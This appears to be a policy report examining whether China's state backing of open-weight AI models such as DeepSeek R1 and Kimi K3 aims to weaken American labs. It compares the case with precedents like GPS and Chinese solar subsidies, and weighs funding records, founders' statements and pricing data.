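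Whether the United States meant to hurt Galileo is disputed. A 1996 presidential policy said that Washington would promote GPS as an international standard, which gave it a reason to discourage competitors. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object to Galileo, though mainly because its signals might interfere with American military ones. The 1996 policy had also promised to end the blurring within ten years, however, and the European Commission did not propose Galileo until 1999. American companies and emergency services also wanted better accuracy. At most, the timing gives reasonable grounds for suspicion, because Washington ended the blurring in the fourth year when it could have waited until the tenth.

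Negotiations over private finance for Galileo collapsed in 2007. The companies bidding to run the system could not agree on how to divide the work, or with the EU on who would bear the risk of poor sales. Free GPS added to that risk, but it was only one of the problems.

The EU then funded Galileo itself, setting aside €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013, partly from unspent farm subsidies. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, and since 2023 the EU has given away a high-accuracy signal that it once planned to sell. European governments built Galileo even though GPS was free because they wanted a navigation system that Washington could not switch off.

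### Open RAN

A mobile phone connects to its network through masts and radio equipment called the radio access network, or RAN. Operators have usually bought all the parts for an area from one manufacturer, because different companies' parts do not work well together. Open RAN is a set of published technical standards that would let operators mix parts from different manufacturers. American companies are strong in the software and chips such a network needs, but the United States has no equipment manufacturer on the scale of China's Huawei.

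In January 2020 a bipartisan group of US senators proposed spending more than $1 billion on Western alternatives to the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. They publicly named the two companies whose position they hoped to weaken, though they also wanted to help American companies and make networks more secure. In 2022 Congress provided $1.5 billion over ten years for a fund to support open networks.

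Huawei was still the world's largest telecom equipment vendor in September 2026, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Open RAN has not reliably brought in new suppliers in the United States either. AT&T awarded the biggest American contract, announced in December 2023 and valued at up to $14 billion, to Ericsson, an established manufacturer.

One reason is that an operator using a free standard still has to buy equipment, make the parts work together and find somebody to fix them when they fail. Chinese state lenders also financed Huawei's customers, and a Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the terms.

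The American effort also came late, after Huawei's equipment was in place. Sharma puts the approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural American networks at $4.98 billion, more than three times the Open RAN fund, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

### Solar panels

China's solar industry is the best evidence that a state can support an aggressive export business for a long time. State banks and local governments have helped manufacturers with loans, land and tax breaks for about two decades. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that this cheap capital produced far more factories than the market needed, and that the surplus pushed prices below what competitors could match. China now controls over 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing.

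The total subsidy is hard to establish because so much of it came as cheap credit and local favours, but the effect on competitors is clearer. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, became insolvent in 2012, and SolarWorld, another German manufacturer, followed in 2017. The United States introduced import duties in 2012, but China kept its position. Chinese officials had ordinary reasons to want factories, jobs and exports, and those reasons would have produced much the same policy without any intention to ruin German companies.

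The manufacturers also sold their panels. Even a panel sold at a loss brings in most of its cost, so each yuan of subsidy supports several yuan of production. A sponsor of free models would have to cover the whole development cost unless its labs could earn money from something else. Even with revenue from sales, years of overcapacity led to heavy losses for China's largest manufacturers in 2024, and that December Beijing reduced the tax rebate on panel exports.

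### How far the cases apply to AI

| Case | Who paid, and how much | Was harm to a rival an aim? | How long it has lasted | What happened to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | US agencies and the Wellcome Trust; $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, mostly for other research | Not originally; possibly when the project sped up | 13 years of work; the data remain free | Celera moved into drugs and stopped selling data in 2005 |
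| GPS | US government; almost nothing extra | Disputed | 26 years | Galileo lost its private finance, and the EU paid |
| Open RAN | US government; a $1.5 billion fund | Yes, among other aims | 4 years since Congress funded it | Huawei is still the largest vendor |
| Solar panels | Chinese state banks and local governments; no reliable total | No clear evidence | About 20 years | Several Western manufacturers failed |

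The cheapest giveaways, such as the more accurate GPS signal, used technology that the sponsor already had or was building for another reason. Likewise, a state whose labs already train strong models could sponsor a release much more cheaply than a state that first had to create a lab.

Celera and Galileo were both vulnerable because they relied on private investors. Celera's sales could not support its research, and Galileo's bidders would not accept the risk of competing with a free service. Free GPS could no longer stop Galileo once European governments took over the funding. This suggests that a spoiler release would be most effective while ministers and investors are still deciding whether to fund a joint project.

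The telecom comparison fails because an AI model is easier to replace than a phone mast. Sharma points out that a ministry using a Chinese model today could retrain on an American one next quarter. A sponsor could therefore spread a model much faster than Huawei spread its equipment, but it could also lose users faster.

The human genome is the most misleading precedent for how long a sponsor must keep funding free releases. Scientists had to finish the sequence only once, and the free version remained useful after April 2003 because Celera could not produce a much better one. AI models are replaced far sooner, and Moonshot released a successor to Kimi K3 in less than four months. At that pace, a sponsor would need to pay for about 15 releases to hold down a rival bloc's prices for five years.

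## What has the Chinese state done for open models?

The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI in plans and speeches since 2017, and it has supported AI companies with cheap electricity, subsidised computing and investment. A lab that kept its weights private could get most of that support just as easily, and the known payments for openness itself are small.

### Open source in the official plans

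Chinese officials were promoting open-source software long before large language models existed. In the early 2000s, the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a government-funded project to replace Microsoft Windows, as Luong recounts in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The policy extended to AI in 2017, when the national AI plan promoted open-source collaboration as a way for universities, companies and the government to combine their strengths, according to Stanford HAI.

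China's Five-Year Plans carry more weight, because they shape public investment and what local governments do. In the 14th plan, published in 2021, the government encouraged open-source communities and wider sharing of software, hardware designs, datasets and application services (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). That list predates ChatGPT and doesn't include model weights. The 15th plan began this year. Luong finds continued support for open source in the draft, but the passages on AI models that Luong quotes are about capability and practical use. The government wants to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence", including AI agents and robots.

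China's cabinet, the State Council, called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem" in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which is mainly about getting AI into factories, laboratories and public services. More specifically, the plan encourages universities and research institutes to count open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess academic work. This rewards academics for openness, but it doesn't apply to companies, which make the strongest Chinese models.

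China has also promoted open source to other countries. In July 2025 the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai adopted China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which promotes open-source collaboration across borders and shared AI resources. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that China actively promoted open-source development and was willing to work on it with other countries, China Daily reported. A year later Xi Jinping gave the opening speech himself and urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

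Xi also promised that over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, build AI application centres with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. None of this requires anybody to publish a model. Another speaker at the conference came closer to committing to that, saying that China would "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The government can easily keep that promise while private companies are publishing strong models at their own expense.

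Official statements can still affect what companies do. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the 2026 conference, describes officials giving broad guidance that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. Her account appears in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China reads Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing was not ready to abandon open source. Some had speculated that rising training costs and safety risks would soon push Chinese companies to close their models. Although the speech came with no funding, it would have been useful guidance for a lab that was undecided about its next release.

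### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal, Russia and Pakistan. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all 29 as Global South countries.

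The organisation aims to widen access to AI technologies and services. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support "an open-source ecosystem", according to the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states.

Members can gain a say in technical standards and a closer relationship with Beijing, which matters more to a country with no frontier lab of its own. Membership cannot bring privileged access to open weights, because anyone, including a company in California, can download them. Xi also did not limit the training places and application centres to members.

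However, the free models help China recruit other countries. Chatham House argues that strong open-weight models with low running costs underpin China's AI diplomacy and its attempt to set international rules. Schaefer thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to build technology-governance organisations, which have not been particularly successful. But she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she calls it a success.

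WAICO supports open source, but its role in open-weight releases looks mostly diplomatic so far. It could eventually sponsor releases directly, for example by paying labs to publish models in members' languages. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in the same week as the signing, and the DigiChina collection calls the timing "seemingly coordinated". Even if the timing was coordinated, that would not show that the state paid for the model or for the decision to publish it.

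### Cheap computing and electricity

Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, so subsidised computing is one of the most useful things a government can give a lab. A compute voucher is a government coupon that pays part of a company's bill for rented computing. If a start-up's cloud bill for training a model is 10 million yuan and its city issues a voucher for 30% of it, the city pays 3 million yuan and the start-up pays 7 million. An ordinary voucher makes training cheaper whether or not the lab releases the model's weights, though a city could limit vouchers to open-weight models.

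The government also subsidises companies that use AI. Luong reports that Beijing helps them pay for API access and for licences to trained models, partly because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software. If anything, this favours labs that charge, because a company that runs free weights on its own servers has no API bill or licence fee to subsidise. In the model by Xu and colleagues discussed earlier, such subsidies can lead a developer to make its AI model less open.

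Discounted electricity is another large subsidy. The inland regions of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills for training and running AI by as much as half. The data centres that benefit often use Chinese-made chips, so the discount supports the domestic chip industry as well as the labs. It doesn't favour open models over closed ones, because both use just as much electricity.

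It is also unclear how much the labs have gained from this capacity. Luong cites a July 2025 report that data centres in the three regions were running at only 20–30% of capacity. Chinese labs were short of computing power at the time, so much of the idle capacity was probably in the wrong place or built with chips they didn't want. Stanford HAI is similarly cautious, saying only that the computing infrastructure the state has helped to build "could be used for AI development".

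Data is the one input where public money clearly supports openness. The government funds large open datasets that others can use freely, including FlagData, a multilingual collection from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit lab. But a company can train a closed model on these datasets without publishing anything in return.

Public bodies have also helped by using open models. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models, according to a report that Stanford HAI cites. Many wanted to run the models on their own premises for security reasons, which is easier when the weights are public. A closed lab could have installed a private copy on an agency's machines, but it would have had to negotiate each installation, whereas an agency could use DeepSeek's published weights without asking. Official demand may therefore have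 given open-weight labs a modest advantage, although an agency that downloads a free model does not necessarily pay the lab.

### Shares in the labs

The Chinese state also buys shares in AI companies, often through guidance funds. The government puts up part of a fund's money, usually brings in other investors, and has the fund buy shares in companies whose industries the government wants to promote. Unlike a grant, this may end up costing the state nothing, because the fund can sell its shares at a profit if the company does well.

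In December 2025, Stanford HAI compared four of the leading open-weight labs and listed state investors for only one, Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University.

| Lab | Main backers listed in December 2025 | Licence for its main open model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Publicly traded company | Apache 2.0, which allows broad use and includes patent rights |
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer | MIT, which has very few conditions |
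| Moonshot | Technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent | Modified MIT, which requires very large commercial users to credit Moonshot |
| Z.ai | Technology companies and state entities | MIT |

Z.ai and DeepSeek used the same licence, which was only slightly more permissive than the other two companies' licences. Four companies are too few to prove much, but a lab at that point did not need a state shareholder to publish a strong model on generous terms.

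DeepSeek has since taken state money. In June 2026 it closed its first outside funding round, which The Information, a technology news site, put at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round*, citing The Information's unnamed sources, reports that the National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion yuan. Other outside investors had to invest through a partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and could not sell for five years. The state fund bought its shares directly, kept its voting rights and was free to sell.

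These terms gave the state a privileged position but a very small share of the votes. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that the round valued the company at about 400 billion yuan. At that price, 1 billion yuan buys about 0.25% of the company. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, and the state's large semiconductor fund did not lead the round, contrary to earlier speculation. The state's shares alone would not let it decide whether DeepSeek publishes its next model, but Beijing can also influence the company in other ways, including regulation.

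The second round was much larger and brought in more state money. In October 2026 DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* identifies several of them from company registration records. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-backed broker, each supplied about 7.7% of the money. China Telecom, also state-owned, invested too.

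DeepSeek has not disclosed the size of the round, but earlier reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan. The records support that figure, since the investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3% of a company valued at about 615.5 billion yuan, a stake worth roughly 106 billion. China Mobile would then have invested about 8 billion yuan, eight times what the national AI fund invested in June, for an indirect stake of about 1.3%. The Citic entity's stake would be the same size.

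None of the reported terms of either round concerns the publication of weights. DeepSeek had already been publishing them for years when the national fund invested. It released R1 under its permissive licence in January 2025, 17 months before the investment, so the fund's money cannot explain that decision. The investment could affect future decisions, since a lab with state shareholders may find it harder to ignore officials who want it to publish or to stop.

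DeepSeek probably did not need the state's money. It first aimed to raise 50 billion yuan in the second round and roughly doubled the target because so many investors wanted to take part. Private investors would probably have bought the state companies' share. Judging by the valuations of the two rounds, the national fund's shares had also gained just over a quarter on paper in about four months. A stake like this is a poor measure of subsidy, because a purely commercial investor would have been happy to buy it too.

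### Rewards for openness itself

A few local programmes single out open source. Luong reports that Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangdong province have each put millions into open-source AI, but does not break the figure down. Stanford HAI finds that some local governments increasingly offer financial and policy support tailored to AI organisations and projects that work with open-source communities. A lab that kept everything private would struggle to qualify, so these programmes are the best evidence that the state is paying for openness.

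The sums look far too small to determine what a leading company does with its best model. A $10 million programme would be less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek raised in October. That much money could matter to a university group deciding whether to spend three months cleaning up its code for publication. It could also pay for developer tools and datasets, which count as open-source AI but are not model weights.

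### How much did the support matter?

Luong describes China's approach as "State-Directed Open AI" and treats sustained state support for open models as the foundation of the labs' progress. Stanford HAI also considers that support substantial, but adds that it has mostly created favourable conditions and has rarely included direct subsidies to open-weight developers. In its account, DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state help. Premier Li invited Liang to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention.

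Luong's main statistical evidence is that the number of Chinese open models grew more than tenfold between 2022 and 2025, from 32 to 337, as state support expanded. The number of American ones less than tripled, from 213 to 622. But China started from a very low base, and the United States added more open models, 409 against 305, without a comparable state programme. Companies in both countries also rushed to build language models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The figures are consistent with an important role for the state, but they would look much the same if Chinese companies had simply been catching up.

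Official encouragement alone doesn't explain much either. Jin and colleagues point out that both China and the United States had policies favouring open-source AI before the US tightened its controls on advanced chips. The leading American labs still kept their best models closed.

Jin and colleagues offer evidence that American policy also had an influence. They measured how often developers forked (copied) public code projects related to language models around major US policy events, such as new chip controls. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China, but by only 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. Chinese developers apparently turned to open AI when access to foreign technology became less certain. However, copying code is a different decision from publishing weights, and the timing cannot separate the effect of the chip controls from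 the effect of whatever Chinese officials did in response.

A commission that advises Congress on the Chinese threat has reason to emphasise Beijing's role in Chinese open models, and Chinese state media have reason to play it down. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, attributes the models' success to technical breakthroughs and wide practical use. It cites a ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads and explains how companies can earn money from open models, but it does not mention state funding.

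Stanford HAI's judgement best fits the state's spending. Public education and research funding have given Chinese labs a large supply of engineers, and subsidised electricity and computing have lowered some of their costs. Because many of these labs publish their weights, general support for AI has produced more and better open models, even though the state paid for very little of the publishing. If these labs stopped publishing their weights, they would still have the engineers, the cheap electricity and the state shareholders.

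The government has also allowed the releases, which requires almost nothing of it. It has shown since its crackdown on technology platforms in late 2020 that it is willing to restrain private companies, so a lab that publishes a frontier model needs at least its tolerance. Official praise for open source makes that tolerance more predictable, and a company planning its next release may value this more than a local grant.

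## Is weakening American labs the purpose?

Weakening American labs is probably not the purpose, or at least not the main one. Nobody has produced evidence that Beijing paid for or ordered an open-weight release to hurt American labs. Chinese companies also have so many other reasons to publish that most of the releases would probably have happened even if nobody in China wanted to harm those labs.

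### Five explanations

The fullest survey of the possible motives is an August 2026 paper by Kotasthane and colleagues for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. It offers five explanations, and more than one can be true. If any one of them were the main motive, we would expect a particular pattern.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Does the state have to intend it? |
|---|---|---|
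| Models are cheap to build | Labs publish less as training costs rise | No |
| Prestige | Labs publish their best models and court attention abroad | No, because founders want recognition too |
| An attack on American labs' income | Labs publish even when it costs them more than it earns them | Only if the attacker is the state and not a company |
| Overinvestment | Labs publish while the market is crowded and stop as it thins out | It has to favour AI, but not openness |
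| Sales of cloud services and hardware | Companies that sell these things publish the most | No |

Kai-Fu Lee estimates that Chinese companies spend less than 10% as much on training as the top American companies, and that their models are 90–95% as capable. Some of the saving may come from distillation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. A lab that has spent little has little to recover, so it can afford to give its model away. But it could also sell the model at a good profit, so low costs don't explain why it would choose to release it for free.

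The overinvestment explanation makes the opposite assumption, that the models are expensive but somebody else absorbs the cost. Capital controls leave Chinese households with little choice but to save in state-owned banks, which gives the state cheap money to steer into favoured industries. Too many companies then enter those industries, as they did in solar panels. By early 2026 Chinese companies had registered 820 language models with the internet regulator. With so many competitors, prices fall so low that a lab gives up very little by publishing its weights. In this account, the state causes the glut but doesn't have to care whether anyone publishes weights or an American company suffers.

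The prestige from an open release is easier to see. DeepSeek's R1 set off a one-day fall of roughly $1 trillion in the value of technology shares and showed people around the world that a Chinese lab could compete near the frontier. A government would welcome that attention, but so would a founder trying to hire researchers.

If the aim is influence abroad, the results are mixed. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for signs that researchers had used a language model in their work. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, an estimated 37.1% of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. The latter is a respectable share for models that few foreign scientists had heard of two years earlier, but much of the growth in open-weight science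 comes from Chinese researchers using Chinese models.

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, supported the cloud explanation in 2025 when he said that his company benefits from open source because "it will drive demand for AI", including the computing power needed to train and run models. Alibaba rents out that computing power. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this growth to developers who build on free Qwen models and pay Alibaba to run them.

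The cloud explanation works less well outside China. *Flooding the AI Frontier*, a blog post by bturtel, the founder of an AI start-up, points out that American companies such as DeepInfra and Cerebras host the leading Chinese models in American data centres, and the Chinese developers earn nothing from that. The explanation also fits DeepSeek and Moonshot poorly, since neither has a large cloud business. Tsai said in 2026 that companies which only develop models struggle to make money from open source, while companies like Alibaba and Google can earn the money back through their other businesses.

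### What the founders say

In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had started a price war by accident. His company had just released a model called V2 that cost 1 yuan per million tokens to run, about one-seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices in response. Liang said his own price still left a small profit.

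Liang also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. He expected competitors to catch up with any closed model before long, and thought the company's real protection was a team that kept learning. Good researchers, he said, like to see others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He did want China to contribute to new technology after decades of freeriding on Western inventions. That ambition supports the prestige explanation, and China could achieve it without OpenAI losing money.

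In May 2026 Liang spoke privately to potential investors, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was authentic, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). If the transcript is authentic, Liang saw openness and low prices as parts of a policy of restraint, giving up some profit to improve the company's chances of building human-level AI.

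Liang also made a business argument to the investors, as Liu (2026) reports in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He said other companies would find it hard to run DeepSeek's models as cheaply as DeepSeek does, so it can publish the weights and still sell access. He aimed to earn back the cost of a batch of servers in about ten months. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that business customers are the lab's biggest source of revenue, and infers that they are paying for API use, because a company that runs the free weights on its own machines pays DeepSeek nothing.

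Liang came closer to the question of harm when he said, according to iFeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), that price cuts are certainly not good for competitors, who will not be cheering. He plainly understood this effect but did not give it as his reason for cutting prices, and many of the competitors he had in mind were presumably Chinese. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, an unofficial translation, also has him complaining that China had "far too many" companies building base models and predicting that three or four would end up in real competition, which fits the overinvestment explanation.

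Liang's statement in the same translation that "the government won't give me a single cent" is weak evidence. According to ChinaTalk, he probably wanted to assure investors that he would manage their money carefully. A state fund also bought shares in that funding round.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has been blunter about rivalry. In March 2024 he said that laggards might open their models "to stir things up", and because a laggard's model had no value if it stayed closed. Of all the founders' statements, this comes closest to expressing a hostile motive. But it describes a losing company that wants to upset the market, and a lagging company in California could reason the same way.

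By August 2025 Yang had opened his own model, Kimi K2. When an interviewer asked whether he had done so out of belief in the technology or as a market manoeuvre, he said it was a mix of both. He gave the example of a start-up that wants to build a legal assistant and can train a specialised version on top of K2. In a 2026 interview with China Daily, which BCCCI republished, he said China's willingness to share models could speed up progress worldwide.

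None of these men has any reason to admit to an economic attack, since a founder who boasted of ruining American labs would invite sanctions. Liang's leaked remarks deserve a bit more weight than the interviews because he thought only investors were listening, and some of them might have been pleased to hear that DeepSeek was going to break OpenAI's business. But all of this evidence is about the companies, and it shows very little about what officials want.

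### The case for an economic attack

In *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Peter Burns argues that the harm to American labs is deliberate. In his account, American labs borrow and raise money for training on the promise of future income from tokens. Chinese labs then copy much of the result cheaply through distillation, while Beijing subsidises their costs and spares them the need to earn a return. The Chinese labs publish the copy so that American labs can no longer charge enough to justify their spending, investors lose interest, and China eventually overtakes a rival it could not have beaten in direct competition. Burns compares this to dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices, except that nobody can take the weights off the market once they are released.

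Burns answers the objection that new technologies always get cheaper by arguing that the timing makes falling prices a weapon. A collapse in profit margins now would come in the middle of construction, with trillions of dollars already committed, whereas a collapse in 2032, after the labs had earned back their investment, would be normal for a maturing industry.

Francis (2026), in Palladium magazine, gives a reason for Beijing to want to weaken American labs. AI already has military uses, and if models learn to build better models without human help, the first country to reach that point could hold a permanent advantage. American companies fund their side of this race largely by selling AI to civilians. A government that fears losing the race would therefore benefit greatly from cutting off that income, even if it made no money by doing so.

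Francis says the open-weight strategy looks like "a brilliant tactic to kneecap a foreign industry" if one treats China as a single rational actor, but he allows that it may be ordinary commoditisation. He thinks the damage to American labs would be the same either way. That is a fair point for someone designing American policy, but it doesn't establish whether anyone intended the damage.

Both articles show that an attack would make sense. They do much less to show that one is happening, and several facts fit badly.

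China does not behave like a single actor here. DeepSeek's low prices in 2024 first hurt other Chinese companies, and shares in Moonshot's Chinese rivals fell after Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot also priced its own K3 service close to the American frontier models, which would be a strange choice if its aim were to destroy American labs' margins.

The subsidies are real, but a closed lab could also collect most of them, as explained in the previous section. Dumping isn't quite the right comparison either, because it usually means charging foreigners less than customers at home, and the weights are free to everyone, including the publishing lab's Chinese competitors. If Liang's account is right, DeepSeek also profits from selling API access.

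The history also fits poorly with a plan to weaken American labs. DeepSeek had committed to publishing its models by 2024, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. Releases from labs that far behind could not have done much to reduce American revenue. The releases came during an investment boom, but companies everywhere publish models during a boom because that is when they are building them.

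Meta is the best evidence that companies release open weights to weaken competitors without government backing. It had no state sponsor and one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, and it published its Llama models for years. Kevin Xu argued in 2023 that open source could serve as a "defensive business lever" for making competitors' advantages disappear, and he applied this to Meta. A company may well publish weights partly to hurt a competitor's business, so a Chinese company that does this to OpenAI might intend the harm for reasons entirely its own.

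### What Chinese texts say

No Chinese official or scholarly text cited in this debate describes harming American labs as an aim. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article cites no such text. It cites Sun Tzu for the idea of winning without fighting, but his work offers little evidence about Chinese AI policy in 2026.

China's official language on openness is older than the contest with American labs. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces Xi Jinping's phrase about encouraging "open source and openness" to the 2017 AI plan, whose drafters could not have known that large language models were coming. Webster also notes that Xi's 2026 speech put security and control right after openness, and reads this as a sign that Beijing has not settled how to balance them with openness.

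Scholars have been more specific. In 2025 the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the journal of the state's main scientific institution, published a special issue on open source. *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence* (Zheng and Li, 2025) compares open and closed models as ways to innovate and build a developer ecosystem. Kotasthane and colleagues quote two other articles from the issue. In one, Yanjun Wu describes DeepSeek's approach as making up for weak hardware with software and "acquiring users through open source". The other, by Yuntao Long and colleagues, credits DeepSeek with raising China's international influence and calls for a national open-source ecosystem.

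This silence is only weak evidence, since a government planning an economic attack would be foolish to announce it. But these scholars write openly about winning users and influence, and if there were a policy of damaging American labs, there might be some sign of it in what they and their colleagues publish.

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce were asking AI companies whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely. This is a better clue to Beijing's purpose, because a government that valued the releases mainly for weakening foreign labs would not be considering restricting foreigners' access to them.

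### Do chip shortages explain the releases?

Another explanation is that Washington's export controls are largely responsible. If they leave a lab with too few chips both to train its next model and to serve the current one, it can publish the weights and let other companies serve the model. Webster counts this among the reasons Chinese start-ups publish. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the chip bans, and in the leaked meeting he still called computing power the biggest bottleneck. Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions after the Kimi K3 launch also fits this explanation.

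Kotasthane and colleagues reject this as the main cause. They accept that serving users is harder than training, because a lab can train on a fixed stock of chips but needs more with every new user. But they point to idle data centres in China and say that older chips can handle ordinary use. They think DeepSeek stopped registering new users in January 2025 because it had not planned for a sudden surge in demand.

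Their main objection is that chip scarcity doesn't explain which labs publish. If it did, the labs with the fewest chips would publish and those with the most would keep their models closed. But Alibaba, which has the largest cloud business and the most AI chips in China, publishes more than anyone. Some smaller start-ups with few chips tried to keep their models closed and charge for access until competition forced them to open up. Meta also published, although it faced no export controls.

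This shows that a lab can have plenty of chips and still want to publish, but scarcity may still matter to a lab that has few. Chinese labs need not all have the same motive. Alibaba can publish to sell cloud services while Moonshot publishes because it cannot serve its own customers. The idle data centres are also weak evidence against scarcity if, as seems likely, the labs cannot make good use of them. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 also takes much more hardware than running a smaller one.

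The chip shortage therefore looks like a real motive for Moonshot and probably for DeepSeek, but not for Alibaba. Where the shortage was a motive, American policy gave the labs a reason to publish that doesn't involve wanting to harm anyone.

### A practice that Beijing did not start

Kotasthane and colleagues also describe a middle position between a planned attack and pure commerce, in which officials may "exploit a structural dynamic they did not create". They find no evidence that the party or the state played a part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. But they think the worldwide reaction to R1 showed officials that free models could win China influence. Officials then put off any plans to restrict these models and began to promote what private companies were already doing.

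This explanation fits the order of events better than the alternatives. DeepSeek chose openness first, then came praise from abroad, and then the invitations and diplomatic promises. The explanation also allows for a hostile motive. Webster suggests that the releases already bring Beijing goodwill and exposure, and that if its leaders also want to retaliate against the United States for the chip controls, cheap open models happen to challenge the American labs' expensive ones. In that case, harm to the labs would be a secondary benefit.

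Luong sees the open-source strategy as more deliberate and calls it "a coherent doctrine". The doctrine Luong describes aims to build up Chinese industry by putting open models into factories and using the data that comes back to improve them. Even if the strategy is as deliberate as Luong says, that aim is different from weakening American labs.

The releases so far do poorly on the three-part test for a spoiler. The state supports the labs, but it has paid for little of the publishing, and no public record shows it ordering a major release. Harming American labs may be among its aims, but the only evidence for this is a plausible motive. The third condition, that the release would not otherwise have happened in that form, is the hardest to meet. Kotasthane and colleagues call the Chinese strategy "overdetermined", meaning that it has more reasons behind it than it needs. Even if a senior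 official had hoped to bankrupt OpenAI, DeepSeek would still have had its own reasons to publish R1.

The evidence cannot rule out private instructions to a lab, which the founders would be unlikely to mention. Most of the evidence also concerns releases that companies were happy to make. Clearer evidence of state direction would be a lab that wanted to keep its best model closed but published it because officials had paid or told it to do so.

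## How much have Chinese open models hurt the closed labs so far?

Chinese open models have probably reduced the American labs' pricing power somewhat, mainly on their cheaper models, but the labs' revenue has kept growing very fast. The loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe what OpenAI and Anthropic would have charged if DeepSeek and Moonshot had kept their weights private.

### How much cheaper are they?

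In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and science. Eighteen months later, Moonshot offered a much smaller discount on Kimi K3. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

| Release | Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of one standard set of tests |
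|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (open) | $0.55 | $2.19 | – |
| | OpenAI o1-preview | $15.00 | $60.00 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| | GLM-5.2 (open) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| | Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

The last column is a better guide to what a customer pays, because models use different numbers of tokens to finish the same job. K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on these tests, which the company Artificial Analysis runs, while the median model produced about 63 million. K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the whole set of tests cost only 29% less. Compared with Fable 5, K3 was 70% cheaper per token but only 57% cheaper for the whole set. K3 also ran at less than half the speed of either model.

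Customers who mainly wanted a low price already had much cheaper options than K3. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and Grok 4.5, a closed American model, completed the tests for less than a third of K3's cost, though they scored lower.

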